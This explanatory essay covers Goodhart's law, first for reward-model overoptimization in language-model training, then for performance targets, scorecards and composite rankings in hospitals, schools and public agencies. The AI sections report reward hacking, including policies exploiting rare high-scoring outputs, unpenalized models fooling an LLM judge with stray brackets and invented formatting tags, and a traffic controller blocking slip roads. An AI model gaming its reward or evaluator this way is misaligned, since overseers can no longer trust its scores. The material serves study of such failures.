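*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when the proxy score has no practical upper limit. It treats the score as true quality plus an error, and its results depend on whether that error is light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Large errors become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of financial returns.

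The difference matters because the KL divergence penalizes rare events very little. Moving a small share s of the probability to an answer with reference probability p adds roughly s × log(s/p) to the divergence. Moving 1% to a one-in-a-billion answer adds only about 0.15 nats, which is less than sampling two answers and keeping the better one adds.

Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. The chance of a reward above 1,000 is then one in a billion. In the light-tailed alternative, the chance of a reward above t is e^−t. The table shows the penalty for two ways to raise the average reward by 10 points or more.

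| Change to the policy | Cost with the heavy tail | Cost with the light tail |
|---|---|---|
| Give 1% of answers a reward above 1,000 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Give 0.001% of answers a reward above 1 million | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make its rewards rarer and larger until the penalty is close to zero. Increasing β does not help, because the reward for some even rarer answer will still outweigh the penalty. Almost all the answers stay the same, so average quality may be no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but whether training produces one depends on how it proceeds. A model would have to produce by chance an answer that the reference policy gives once in a billion tries, or approach it by small steps.

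The penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Developers can then reach any level of quality by gradually lowering β, provided quality has no upper limit. Both conditions on the errors are necessary. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and the reward model makes errors only on answers of ordinary quality, overrating and underrating them equally often. If those errors are large enough, the very highest scores go mostly to ordinary answers that the model overrated. Selecting those answers does not improve quality, even though the errors have light tails and average zero.

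The researchers tested which case applies in practice using two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens.

They also searched for token strings that Starling would score extremely highly. Llama was so unlikely to write the highest-scoring string they found that using it for 1% of answers would move the policy 13.35 nats from Llama, about as far as picking the best of 1.7 million samples would, and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. Developers don't need to worry about that string, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove,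 that the errors are light-tailed.

These measurements do not explain the decline in the 2022 curves, since light-tailed, independent errors should not cause overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are related, so that text which exploits the reward model also tends to be bad. The reward models used in 2022 may also have had heavier tails. A developer could rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward, but in some jobs the extremes matter. A stock-trading program with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

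### Charging more for rare behaviour

Several researchers have proposed replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, written χ². It averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ² = average over the policy's answers of (policy probability / reference probability − 1)

Moving 1% of probability to a one-in-a-billion answer makes that answer 10 million times as likely. This change has a KL divergence of 0.15 but a χ² of about 100,000. If the reward's standard deviation is finite, raising the average reward by x standard deviations requires a χ² of at least x², however heavy the tails. A policy therefore cannot gain enormous average reward while keeping χ² small.

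Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used χ² to prove a lower limit on real improvement. They start from the reason people choose a proxy, which is that it correlates with the goal in familiar behaviour. If r is that correlation under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where both gains are in standard deviations. Suppose training raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations at a χ² of 1. If r = 0.8, the true reward has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If r = 0.3, the right-hand side is negative and the formula guarantees nothing. A developer can estimate r by having people rate a sample of the reference policy's answers.

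Laidlaw and colleagues also changed what the penalty compares. In one of their simulations, a program gives insulin to people with diabetes and is trained on a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. At each decision, the trained program gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy would, but over time these small reductions take patients' blood glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on each action stays small in this case, so the researchers penalized differences in how often the program reaches each situation and takes a given action there. Estimating this difference requires an extra network, which makes the method harder to use. The two kinds of penalty are identical for a chatbot that gives one answer, but they differ for a model that holds long conversations or uses tools.

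The table gives the true reward in three of their tests, and a higher reward is better. In the traffic test, a few self-driving cars had to reduce everyone's travel time, and the proxy was average speed. The chatbot test again used a large reward model to supply the true reward.

| Training | Chatbot | Insulin (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 16.37 | −72.6 | −2.28 |
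| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −1.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −1.29 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | — | −48.9 | −1.25 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | — | −47.6 | −1.15 |

Without a penalty, the cars blocked the slip roads to speed up traffic on the motorway, leaving other drivers stuck. Human drivers almost never do this, which is why any of the penalties could prevent it. For insulin, the choice between KL and χ² hardly mattered, while comparing situations made a large difference. For the chatbot, χ² did better than KL, but by less than the variation between KL runs, although the χ² runs were more consistent. Each row shows the result for the best of several penalty strengths, and a developer who cannot see the true reward might not find that strength. The unpenalized runs continued until they had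 hacked the proxy, so the table does not show whether stopping early would have worked as well.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) applied χ² to Direct Preference Optimization, which uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. If a policy is optimal, the difference in reward between two answers equals β times the difference in the logarithms of their probability ratios. The developer can therefore adjust the policy until its own probabilities predict which answers people prefer, without training a reward model. Huang and colleagues change one line of the method, replacing the logarithm with a function that also includes the ratio itself.

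The change gives a stronger guarantee about learning from a fixed set of human comparisons. Suppose the data contain many short answers and few long ones. With the new method, how much data the developer needs to match a good policy that gives short answers depends on how well the data cover short answers. With a KL penalty, the developer may also need good coverage of long answers, because a few that people happened to overrate can mislead the training. The proof assumes that each answer has a score that determines people's choices. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no such scores exist, and Huang and colleagues show that no method can offer the same guarantee.

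A χ² penalty discourages rare answers more strongly than a KL penalty does, whether the answers are good or bad. If the reference policy finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, a policy that gives the proof half the time has a KL divergence of about 6 nats from the reference but a χ² divergence of about 250,000.

### Penalizing only what the reward model has not seen

The reference policy is a convenient anchor, but the developer's real concern is whether the reward model can judge an answer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes penalizing answers only when they fall outside the range covered by the reward model's training data.

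Their reward model has a second output, which predicts the next token in the answers it was trained on. If the policy chooses a token to which this output gives zero probability, the method assigns that token the lowest possible value. It does not change the value of any other token. Neural networks rarely give a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a developer needs to set a cut-off probability.

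Dai and colleagues tested whether this boundary marks where the reward model fails. They compared each answer from training with the starting model's answer to the same prompt, and checked whether the reward model preferred the same one as a larger gold model. The two models agreed on 75.91% of the answers inside the boundary but only 58.10% of those outside, where random guessing would give 50% agreement. In ordinary training, answers outside the boundary became more common as the gold score fell. With the new method, they stayed rare, and the gold score kept rising at distances where runs with a KL penalty had already begun overoptimizing.

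This gives a rare but good answer a better chance, provided that people have rated something like it. It does not help with errors inside the boundary, where the reward model's preferences still differed from the gold model's on about a quarter of pairs. If raters liked flattery and the training data contain plenty of it, flattery counts as familiar and is not penalized. Dai and colleagues also warn that the reward model may be unable to score any answer to an unfamiliar prompt reliably. Most of their evidence comes from a gold model, whose preferences are more consistent than people's.

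### Moving the reference during training

A fixed reference becomes more restrictive as a model improves, because the penalty applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones. One solution is to replace the reference with a copy of the current policy at regular intervals. Ackermann and colleagues did this every 200 training steps in most of their experiments.

In theory, these reference resets simply weaken the penalty. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies every answer's probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the total. After k rounds the policy is

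reference probability × exp(k × reward/β) / Z

which is the optimum for a single round with a penalty of β/k. In the earlier example, four rounds at β = 4 would raise the hack's share from 5% to 53%, just as one round at β = 1 would.

The experiments did not turn out that way. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a gold reward model as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred a trained model's summary to a reference summary.

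| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Neither choosing a smaller β from the start nor lowering β in steps matched these gains. In one comparison, runs with and without resets reached similar proxy scores, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score.

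Ackermann and colleagues explain this by the shape of the reward around the policy. Some policies earn a high proxy score that collapses if their parameters change slightly. They argue that a peak this sharp is usually a mistake in the reward model, because the true quality of an answer should not change much when the answer barely changes. Within each round, the reward stopped rising, and then the policy moved to a flatter region where the reward model made fewer errors. The next round then began with a more accurate proxy.

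If flatness is what helps, a developer can aim for it directly with gradient regularization, which penalizes steepness and needs no reference policy. Training follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which the reward rises fastest and how steeply it rises. Gradient regularization calculates the gradient, shifts the model's parameters slightly along it, calculates it again and uses the difference to adjust training towards flatter regions. In the instruction-following experiment, it produced win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% for the three model sizes, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for the KL penalty. Resets did slightly better than the KL penalty for the smallest model and worse for the other two, so their success at summarizing may not carry over to other tasks.

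The theory behind this assumes that answers vary continuously, but text is discrete. A reward model could also be wrong over a wide, flat region. For example, if it gave every long answer two extra points, the error would not show up in the gradient. The researchers acknowledge that gradient regularization could make such a case worse, though they did not observe one.

Neither method improves the reward model itself, which developers can do by collecting new human comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that if k equal rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, cover a total distance d, the final gold score rises by b × d × log k. The estimate assumes that every round follows the same curve, which they did not test, and it cannot hold for a very large number of short rounds.

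### Reasoning models trained without the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models now omit the KL penalty. When a task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics, a simple rule can reward correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues report that recent training of this kind has generally dropped the penalty. They name two open models from 2025, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, whose developers removed it, and a third, Kimi K2, whose developers kept it to make training more stable. Three examples are too few to estimate how common the omission is, and they exclude companies that keep their training methods secret.

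The main reasons for leaving out the penalty are that it slows training, may not improve the result, and keeps the model close to its starting point. This closeness matters most when the starting model rarely solves the problems, because the penalty then holds back the rare correct solutions. The penalty also has less to protect against, since a rule that compares a final answer with the correct one is harder to fool than a reward model.

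That protection disappears when another language model checks the answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and checked their answers with either a rule or a small judging model that was given the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the trained models solved.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
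|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty made the smaller model worse and the larger one no better. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability without some restraint. Unpenalized models learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags. The researchers did not tune the strength of either penalty for these tests, so a better choice of β might have narrowed the gap between the KL penalty and gradient regularization.

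Rules also leave some room for gaming. The rule in this experiment also gave points for formatting the answer correctly, and the unpenalized small model concentrated on these easier points, which hurt its accuracy. A developer who drops the penalty because a rule checks the answers should reconsider if a judging model later takes over part of the scoring.

### Targets based on last year's performance

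Public bodies also set targets relative to past behaviour, usually by asking an organization to improve on its own last result. This seems fair to a struggling hospital, which does not have to match an excellent one, but it gives staff a reason to hold back, since a good year leads to a harder target. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A well-known example is the Soviet factory whose planners raised its quota whenever its output exceeded it.

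Suppose a clinic earns £100 for every operation above its target, and next year's target equals this year's total. An extra operation earns £100 now but costs £100 next year, so a manager who expects to stay gains nothing from it, while one who is about to leave gains the full £100. If the target rose by only half of any improvement, the extra operation would still be worth £50 to the manager who stays. Keeping the same target for five years would restore most of the incentive, but managers would then have a strong reason to do fewer operations in the fifth year. The regulator could avoid the problem by basing each clinic's target on the results of similar clinics, as long as the clinics do not agree to hold back.

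A fixed reference policy avoids the ratchet effect because the developer freezes it before training begins. Nothing the model does in training can change it, so holding back has no later benefit. The penalty also applies to any departure from the reference policy, whether it raises or lowers the score, whereas the clinic's performance target rises only when its results improve.

A closer administrative equivalent would compare how a hospital works now with a fixed record of how it worked before the target. At Stafford, a sudden rise in transfers to the clinical decision unit would have stood out even if nobody had thought to forbid them. But a hospital that opened a properly staffed unit for short stays would stand out too. Using the comparison to decide where to send inspectors would be safer than using it to fine hospitals automatically.

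Resetting the reference changes the point from which distance is measured, but it doesn't make the next round harder the way a higher quota does. It removes the penalty for the distance the model has already moved. Ordinary training also rewards each answer when the model gives it, so the model has no incentive to hold back until after a reset. The risk is that a bad habit becomes part of the new reference. If the model is opening one answer in five with a compliment when the developer resets the reference, it can keep doing so without penalty.

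## Using several measures: balanced scorecards and composite indicators

A threshold target or a KL penalty leaves a flawed measure in place and limits how far anyone pursues it. Managers more often try to fix the measurement by adding measures, hoping that one will capture neglected work. In 1956, the management scholar V. F. Ridgway warned that this would not be enough, describing harm from single measures, several measures used together, and composites that merge several measures into one number.

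According to a summary by James R. Martin, an accounting professor, the single measures Ridgway described failed in ways that multitask theory would later explain. An employment office judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held, so they rushed and placed few applicants in jobs. Investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, so near the end of each month they picked quick, easy cases over more urgent ones. Factory managers chasing monthly production records neglected repairs.

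In 1954 the management writer Peter Drucker proposed eight objectives for a business, from profitability to public responsibility. Ridgway objected that a manager with eight objectives has to judge whether an improvement in one is worth a loss in another, and may relieve the pressure to improve one measure by letting others slip. A composite reduces that temptation because its weights specify how much each measure counts. But Ridgway also reported that an Air Force composite led to tension, low morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. His cases show that every kind of measure can do harm, though they don't show how often.

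Reporting a measure without rewarding it may not avoid the problem either. According to *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, Psych Safety's guide to Ridgway's 1956 article, his most quoted point is that people tend to treat even a measure meant only for information as a definition of what matters in their job.

### The case for a balanced scorecard

Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced the balanced scorecard in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1992. They wanted senior managers to have a list of measures short enough that they would read it, covering finance, customers, internal processes, and learning and innovation. A manager who sees all four together can notice that profit rose because the company cut its training budget, which the accounts alone would not show. Eileen Taylor (2004), summarizing later research, explains that each division is supposed to choose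 measures that fit its own strategy, so a sales division might track customer satisfaction while a factory tracks quality.

The reader of a scorecard decides case by case how much each measure counts against the others, and can make allowances for a flood or a half-finished building. Because the people under review don't know the weights in advance, the scorecard is harder for them to game, but favouritism is also harder for them to prove. The designer of a composite indicator sets the weights once, and everyone can then work out where an extra hour of effort would raise the score most.

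In theory, enough measures could remove the distortion altogether. *Performance Measure Congruity* gives a formal definition of a balanced scorecard and proves that, with such a scorecard, a principal can get exactly the work it wants from an agent who does not mind risk. A small example shows what this demands of the weights. Suppose an hour of careful nursing is worth 3 to a hospital and an hour spent speeding up admissions is worth 2. A patient survey rises by one point for an hour of either, and a waiting-time index rises by one point only for an hour spent on speed. The hospital could pay 3 for each survey point and deduct 1 for each waiting-time point:

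3 × (care + speed) − 1 × speed = 3 × care + 2 × speed

This matches the value of the work. The negative weight corrects for the survey, which by itself would reward speed too much. A committee that chose weights by how important each measure seemed would be unlikely to pick one that looks so absurd. If an hour spent training junior nurses is worth 4 but raises neither measure, no pair of weights will reward it.

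### What evaluators do with a page of measures

Adding a measure to a scorecard protects the work it covers only if evaluators pay attention to it. Lipe and Salterio (2000), in *The Balanced Scorecard*, tested this with 58 MBA students. Each student judged the managers of two divisions of a clothing company, using a scorecard, a description of the division's strategy and a target for every measure. The researchers varied how well a division did on the measures that both divisions used and, separately, on the measures unique to it. Only good results on the shared measures raised the ratings.

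Taylor links this to earlier psychological research, in which people gave more weight to information that they had about every option. Superiors can easily compare divisions on a shared measure, while a figure that only one division reports is hard to interpret. But each division chose its unique measures to capture its own strategy. A manager who learns that superiors ignore these measures has little reason to work on them, and the scorecard then has a weakness that nobody can see from the list of measures.

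Other experiments suggest that the neglect depends on how the company uses the scorecard. Banker, Chang and Pizzini, in an article also titled *The Balanced Scorecard*, again found that evaluators relied more on shared measures than on unique ones. But evaluators who received details of how particular measures served the division's strategy gave those measures more weight than the shared ones. Gagne, Hollister and Tully, in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, found that their evaluators used both kinds. Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004), in another article titled *The Balanced Scorecard*, found that evaluators made more use of the unique measures when they had to justify their ratings to a superior, or when an independent third party vouched for the quality of the measures.

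Evaluators who award real bonuses have further reasons to depart from the scorecard. Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer (2003) studied several years of bonus decisions at Global Financial Services, an international retail bank whose supervisors could weight the scorecard's measures as they saw fit. Martin reports in his note on the study that supervisors ignored some measures, used factors that were not on the scorecard, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. They put more weight on financial measures than on others, and they did not favour the non-financial measures that best predicted later financial results, although predicting those results is one of the main reasons for having a scorecard. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scheme.

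This evidence comes from a single bank, and some of the supervisors' departures may have sensibly corrected for things the scorecard missed. Even so, employees who cannot tell what earns a bonus may put their effort into pleasing the supervisor. The bank could have avoided the complaints by fixing the weights, but that would have turned the scorecard into a composite indicator, with weights that staff could learn to exploit.

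### When more measures helped

The best evidence for fuller measurement comes from a different bank. Manthei and Sliwka (2018), in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, analysed an experiment at a German retail bank that paid each branch a bonus pool when the branch met its profit target. Branch managers divided the pool among their staff, largely by personal judgement. In a representative group of branches, the bank gave managers a figure for each employee's contribution to profit across its products and told them to use it when setting targets and bonuses. The other branches continued as before.

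Manthei and Sliwka explain their predictions with a model in which managers have limited time to watch employees. An hour spent checking on a very profitable product reveals more about an employee's total contribution than an hour spent on a minor one, so managers concentrate on the main product, and staff learn that minor products go unnoticed. Complete figures should correct this, especially in large branches, where each manager has more people to watch.

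The results mostly fit the model. Profits in the larger branches rose by more than 5%, mainly because staff sold more of the products that had made up a smaller share of sales. Staff in the small branches also sold more of these products but significantly fewer of the core ones, so they seem to have shifted their effort rather than increased it.

Staff also gamed the start date to some extent. Those in the chosen branches began arranging more customer appointments as soon as they heard about the change, but profits rose only once the new measures took effect. Manthei and Sliwka infer that employees delayed sales until the sales would count in their personal figures. A before-and-after comparison that ignored this delay would credit the new measures with sales that would otherwise have happened slightly earlier.

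The bank also had the advantage of a common unit, which most public bodies lack. It could add up loans, savings plans and credit cards in euros, so its goal determined the weights. A hospital has no common unit for comparing a shorter wait with a safer operation, so somebody has to choose the weights.

Evidence from a wider range of firms is more ambiguous. Ittner, Larcker and Randall (2003), in *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, found that firms which made more use of a broad set of measures, especially non-financial ones, had higher stock market returns than firms with similar strategies that used them less. This is a correlation, and successful firms may have more money to spend on measurement. Firms that had formally adopted the balanced scorecard were more satisfied with their measurement systems, but adoption had almost no association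 with economic performance. Ittner and colleagues also found little evidence that closely matching measures to a firm's strategy improves performance. Albertsen and Lueg (2014) reviewed the research on balanced scorecards and called the tool's relevance "unproven".

### Fifty targets and one grade

The English star ratings combined a scorecard with a composite. Each year, officials reduced about 50 kinds of target to a single grade for each trust, and by the middle of the decade the system covered about 600 organisations of five types. Performance on a small group of key targets, mostly about waiting times and finances, determined whether a trust could do well. The other targets formed a balanced scorecard, which helped separate good trusts from the best. Trusts with a high grade got more freedom from central control.

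Trusts improved what the key targets measured. At the end of March 2003, according to Bevan and Hood, hardly any patients in England had officially waited more than a year for planned admission to hospital. The figure was 10% of the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which published star ratings. Bad record-keeping alone can't explain such a large gap, though the countries differed in other ways too.

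The grade was a much poorer guide to the quality of treatment. In 2004, Kathryn Rowan and colleagues compared trusts' star ratings with the clinical quality of their adult critical care and found no relationship. Bevan and Hood conclude that a three-star trust could contain a scandalously poor service and a zero-star trust an excellent one. Their examples include the children's heart surgery unit in Bristol, where high death rates in the 1990s led to a public inquiry. Such failures would not have lowered a trust's rating, because those deaths did not count towards it.

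Adding targets did not close this gap because the missing information was the hardest to collect. Bevan and Hood divide the work that a government cares about into three parts. There are good measures for the first, imperfect measures for the second, and no usable data for the third. Much of clinical quality fell into the third. Crude death rates existed, but a hospital that takes sicker patients will have more deaths however well it treats them. Ministers promised to publish properly adjusted death rates for heart surgery from 2004 but could not get the detailed data in time.

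Publishing death rates can give surgeons an incentive to avoid high-risk patients. About 2% of patients die in the kinds of surgery that Bevan and Hood discuss. For a surgeon who does 100 such operations a year, one more death raises the rate from 2% to 3%, which looks like a 50% deterioration. There are anecdotal reports that some surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain. Adding a measure to protect quality might therefore leave some patients without an operation.

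A composite also carries over any false figures in its component measures. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which checks central government spending, reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed a mistaken procedure, while others looked deliberate. Five of the nine were discovered only after pressure from outsiders. A reader who sees a two-star rating instead of 50 separate results is unlikely to notice that one result looks odd.

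### How small choices reorder a league table

Even with honest data, the designer of a composite indicator can change the ranking by changing the weights. The table shows three imaginary hospitals with scores out of 100. In one version, waiting times count for 50% of the total, safety for 30% and the patient survey for 20%. In the other, waiting times and safety count for 40% each, and the survey still counts for 20%.

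| Hospital | Waiting | Safety | Survey | Total at 50/30/20 | Total at 40/40/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashford | 90 | 60 | 70 | 77.0 | 74.0 |
| Barley | 70 | 80 | 74 | 73.8 | 74.8 |
| Carr | 80 | 72 | 72 | 76.0 | 75.2 |

Ashford drops from first to last, although its care has not changed and both sets of weights look reasonable. Under the second set of weights, Ashford loses the top grade if that grade starts at 75, but all three hospitals earn it if it starts at 74.

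Rankings of real hospitals are just as sensitive. In *How robust are hospital ranks based on composite performance measures?*, Jacobs, Goddard and Smith (2005) built a composite from indicators for 117 English acute hospitals. They separated variation a hospital could control from variation it could not, then simulated the ranking many times with different weights and rules for combining scores. Random variation alone made the scores very uncertain. Subtle changes to the method moved some hospitals almost half the length of the table.

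In the follow-up *Public services*, Jacobs, Goddard and Smith (2006) extended the analysis to several years of NHS star ratings and to England's similar grades for local authorities. They again concluded that technical judgements in building a composite could significantly affect the result. According to the University of York (2007), where the researchers worked, a poor position could lead to a change of leadership and a good one to greater freedom from government control. Some managers may therefore have lost their jobs, and others gained freedom, because of how the measures were weighted.

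A single grade can hide how much a hospital's performance varies from one measure to another. *Properties of the Overall Hospital Star Ratings and Consumer Choice* examined the ratings of one to five stars that American hospitals received in February 2019. On a typical measure, 12% of one-star hospitals scored in the best quarter of all hospitals and 16% of five-star hospitals scored in the worst quarter. Both figures would be about 25% if the stars carried no information, so the stars were somewhat informative. But a patient who needs one particular operation could easily choose the wrong hospital by relying on them. No hospital was close to the best or the worst in every area. The overall scores were also close together, and small changes in method matter most when scores are close.

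### Where the gaming went in three composites

In 2016, England began judging all its secondary schools by a composite called Progress 8. The Department for Education wanted to stop schools concentrating on borderline pupils, as they had when the main measure was the share of pupils who earned five good grades. Progress 8 compares each pupil's results at 16 with those of pupils nationally who had similar scores at 11, so an improvement by any pupil counts. The measure covers eight subjects. Mathematics counts double, as does English in most cases. Three of the other subjects come from a group that includes science, history and languages, and the remaining three can come from a wide range of approved qualifications.

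Schools found that they could easily fill the open places with the European Computer Driving Licence, a certificate in basic computer skills. They could reportedly teach it in a few days, yet it counted as much as a two-year course in music. More than 100,000 pupils took it in 2016. If it replaced a grade worth three points with one worth seven, a pupil's total would rise by four points and, because the formula divides by ten, the progress score would rise by 0.4 of a grade. Progress 8 compares schools with a national average, so no school would gain if they all did this, but a school that refused would fall behind. The department stopped counting the certificate from 2018.

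Borderline pupils lost their special importance, as the department had intended, but schools gamed the list of approved qualifications instead. They could also game the list of pupils, because Progress 8 credits a pupil's results to the school that has the pupil on its roll in January of the final year. A school can therefore raise its average if weak pupils leave before then. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, uses the term "off-rolling" for removing pupils in the school's interest instead of theirs.

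Medicare Advantage insurers in the United States found they could raise their ratings by merging contracts. These companies offer private health plans to people who qualify for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans. The government combines dozens of measures into a rating of up to five stars and pays extra for members in contracts with at least four. It rates the whole contract, which may cover many plans in different states. An insurer could merge a contract with 3.5 stars into one with 4.5, keep the higher rating for everyone, and collect the bonus for members whose care had not changed. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, documented the practice and urged a change.

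Congress closed most of this gap in 2018. For later mergers, the rating has to reflect both contracts in proportion to their membership. If a contract with 90,000 members and 3.5 stars merges into one with 10,000 members and 4.5 stars, the average is 3.6, which rounds to 3.5, and the insurer gets no bonus. But if a contract with 40,000 members and 3.5 stars merges into one with 60,000 members and 4 stars, the average of 3.8 rounds up to 4, and the insurer gets the bonus for all 100,000 members. The real calculation averages individual measures, so the outcome could differ slightly, but any rule with a cut-off leaves some mergers worth making for the rating alone.

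The World Bank's *Doing Business* index ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In 2021 an investigation that the bank had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale found that the index's own compilers had altered its data. China would have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition, published in October 2017, while the bank was seeking more capital from its member countries. Senior management pressed staff to improve that result. Staff considered changing the method, for example by counting Hong Kong's data with China's, and in the end altered figures on starting a business, borrowing and paying taxes. China came out 78th, the same place as the year before. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, disputed the investigators' account of her role.

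The index combined ten areas of regulation, and small changes in three of them were enough to move China seven places. Using many measures gave no protection, because there were more figures to adjust and each adjustment was too small to attract attention. The bank's own review of the 2020 edition found irregularities in the data for three more countries, though not every irregularity improved the country's ranking. Azerbaijan, for example, was ranked 34th when it should have been 28th. The bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, gives separate scores for different areas and no overall ranking.

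### England's attempts to replace the four-hour target

Emergency departments provide a test of the opposite change, from one measure to several. In April 2011 the government introduced eight indicators intended to replace the four-hour target. They covered total time in the department, time to first assessment, time to treatment, the share of patients who left without being seen, the share who returned unexpectedly, review by a senior doctor, patients' experience, and treatment of certain conditions without a hospital stay.

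Several of these indicators measured the effects of earlier forms of gaming. A hospital that discharged patients too early to meet the limit would see more of them return, and one that ignored patients after they had passed the limit would see more give up and leave. Individual indicators could still be gamed. For example, a hospital could improve its time to first assessment by sending a nurse to greet patients for a few seconds at the door, but this would not have improved its time to treatment.

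The bundle never really replaced the four-hour target. Hospitals kept reporting the share of patients who left within four hours, and by 2012/13 the national planning rules again required 95%. NHS England tried again to replace the target in 2019, when 14 trusts began testing alternatives, including the average time in the department. In December 2020 it consulted on a set of ten measures, but the government did not adopt them as a replacement, and the trial sites returned to reporting against the four-hour target in 2023.

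It is hard to draw conclusions about gaming from this history, because the eight indicators were introduced everywhere at once, while managers still had the old standard in mind. It does suggest that a bundle of indicators has a political weakness. When the indicators move in different directions, they give no clear answer, so people who need one will tend to pick a favourite indicator or ask for a composite.

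### Replacing measures as agencies learn to game them

A government can also accept that agencies will game its measures, and change the measures whenever it discovers how agencies are gaming them. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied a long-running example, the training programme under the American Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. Local agencies trained poor and unemployed people, and states paid bonuses to those agencies that met numerical standards. One early standard was the share of trainees who had a job on the day they formally left the programme.

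The agencies had some choice over that day. They could keep someone enrolled for up to 90 days after training ended while waiting for the person to find work, and they could decide which year a failure counted in. Suppose an agency needs a 60% success rate and has 55 trainees with jobs and 40 without. If everyone leaves by the end of the year, the rate is 55 out of 95, or 58%, and the agency gets no bonus. If it holds back five of the unemployed trainees until the new year, the rate is 55 out of 90, or 61%, and it earns the bonus. Courty and Marschke found that agencies timed departures to increase their awards, and that this gaming used up resources and reduced the benefit of the training.

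The Department of Labor revised the measures as such problems came to light. It added standards for employment and earnings about three months after trainees left, so a job that lasted only until the day a trainee left no longer looked like a success. It also dropped a standard for the cost of each placement, which had encouraged agencies to choose short, cheap courses. The revisions removed particular tricks, but the new measures were slower and noisier because later outcomes take longer to collect and depend more on the local economy.

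Courty and Marschke (2008) used this history to test for distortion statistically. They compared how closely a measure tracked the programme's real effect on earnings before and after agencies were rewarded for raising it, and found signs that the relationship weakened. A designer who chooses measures by how well they predicted the goal in old data will therefore expect too much of them.

Christian Schuster gives governments similar advice today in *Performance, not theatre*. He recommends combining a wider set of numbers with qualitative evidence, trying to predict how people will game each measure, and revising measures when gaming appears, even if the headline figures look good. He also warns against relying on figures that come only from the people under review. Cheaper analysis of digital records makes some of this easier. For example, an analyst can compare unemployment claims offices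 on speed, appeals and complaints together, adjusting for differences in caseload.

Schuster writes that the English ambulance ratings did not lead ambulances to produce more value for patients, which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. Inspectors found no altered times at most services, and reaching a patient whose heart has stopped a few minutes sooner can save a life. Nobody measured outcomes well enough to know whether such gains outweighed the losses to rural patients.

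### League tables return to the NHS

England gave up star ratings in 2005 but has since introduced a very similar system. In September 2025, NHS England published league tables of 205 trusts, with separate tables for acute hospitals, ambulance services, and mental health and community services. NHS England scores each trust on measures including waiting times, safety, patient and staff experience, and finances. It averages these scores, ranks the trusts and places each in one of four groups, with a fifth for those that need intensive help. It updates the tables every quarter. The best performers gain more freedom, as three-star trusts once did.

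Moorfields Eye Hospital came first among acute trusts in the first edition, followed by other specialist hospitals. The Queen Elizabeth Hospital in King's Lynn, a general hospital in a building with a failing roof, came last. An eye hospital and a general hospital treat different patients, so part of the gap between them reflects the kind of work they do rather than how well they do it. The King's Fund, a health policy think tank, objected that a single ranking cannot give the public a meaningful picture of a large trust with many services.

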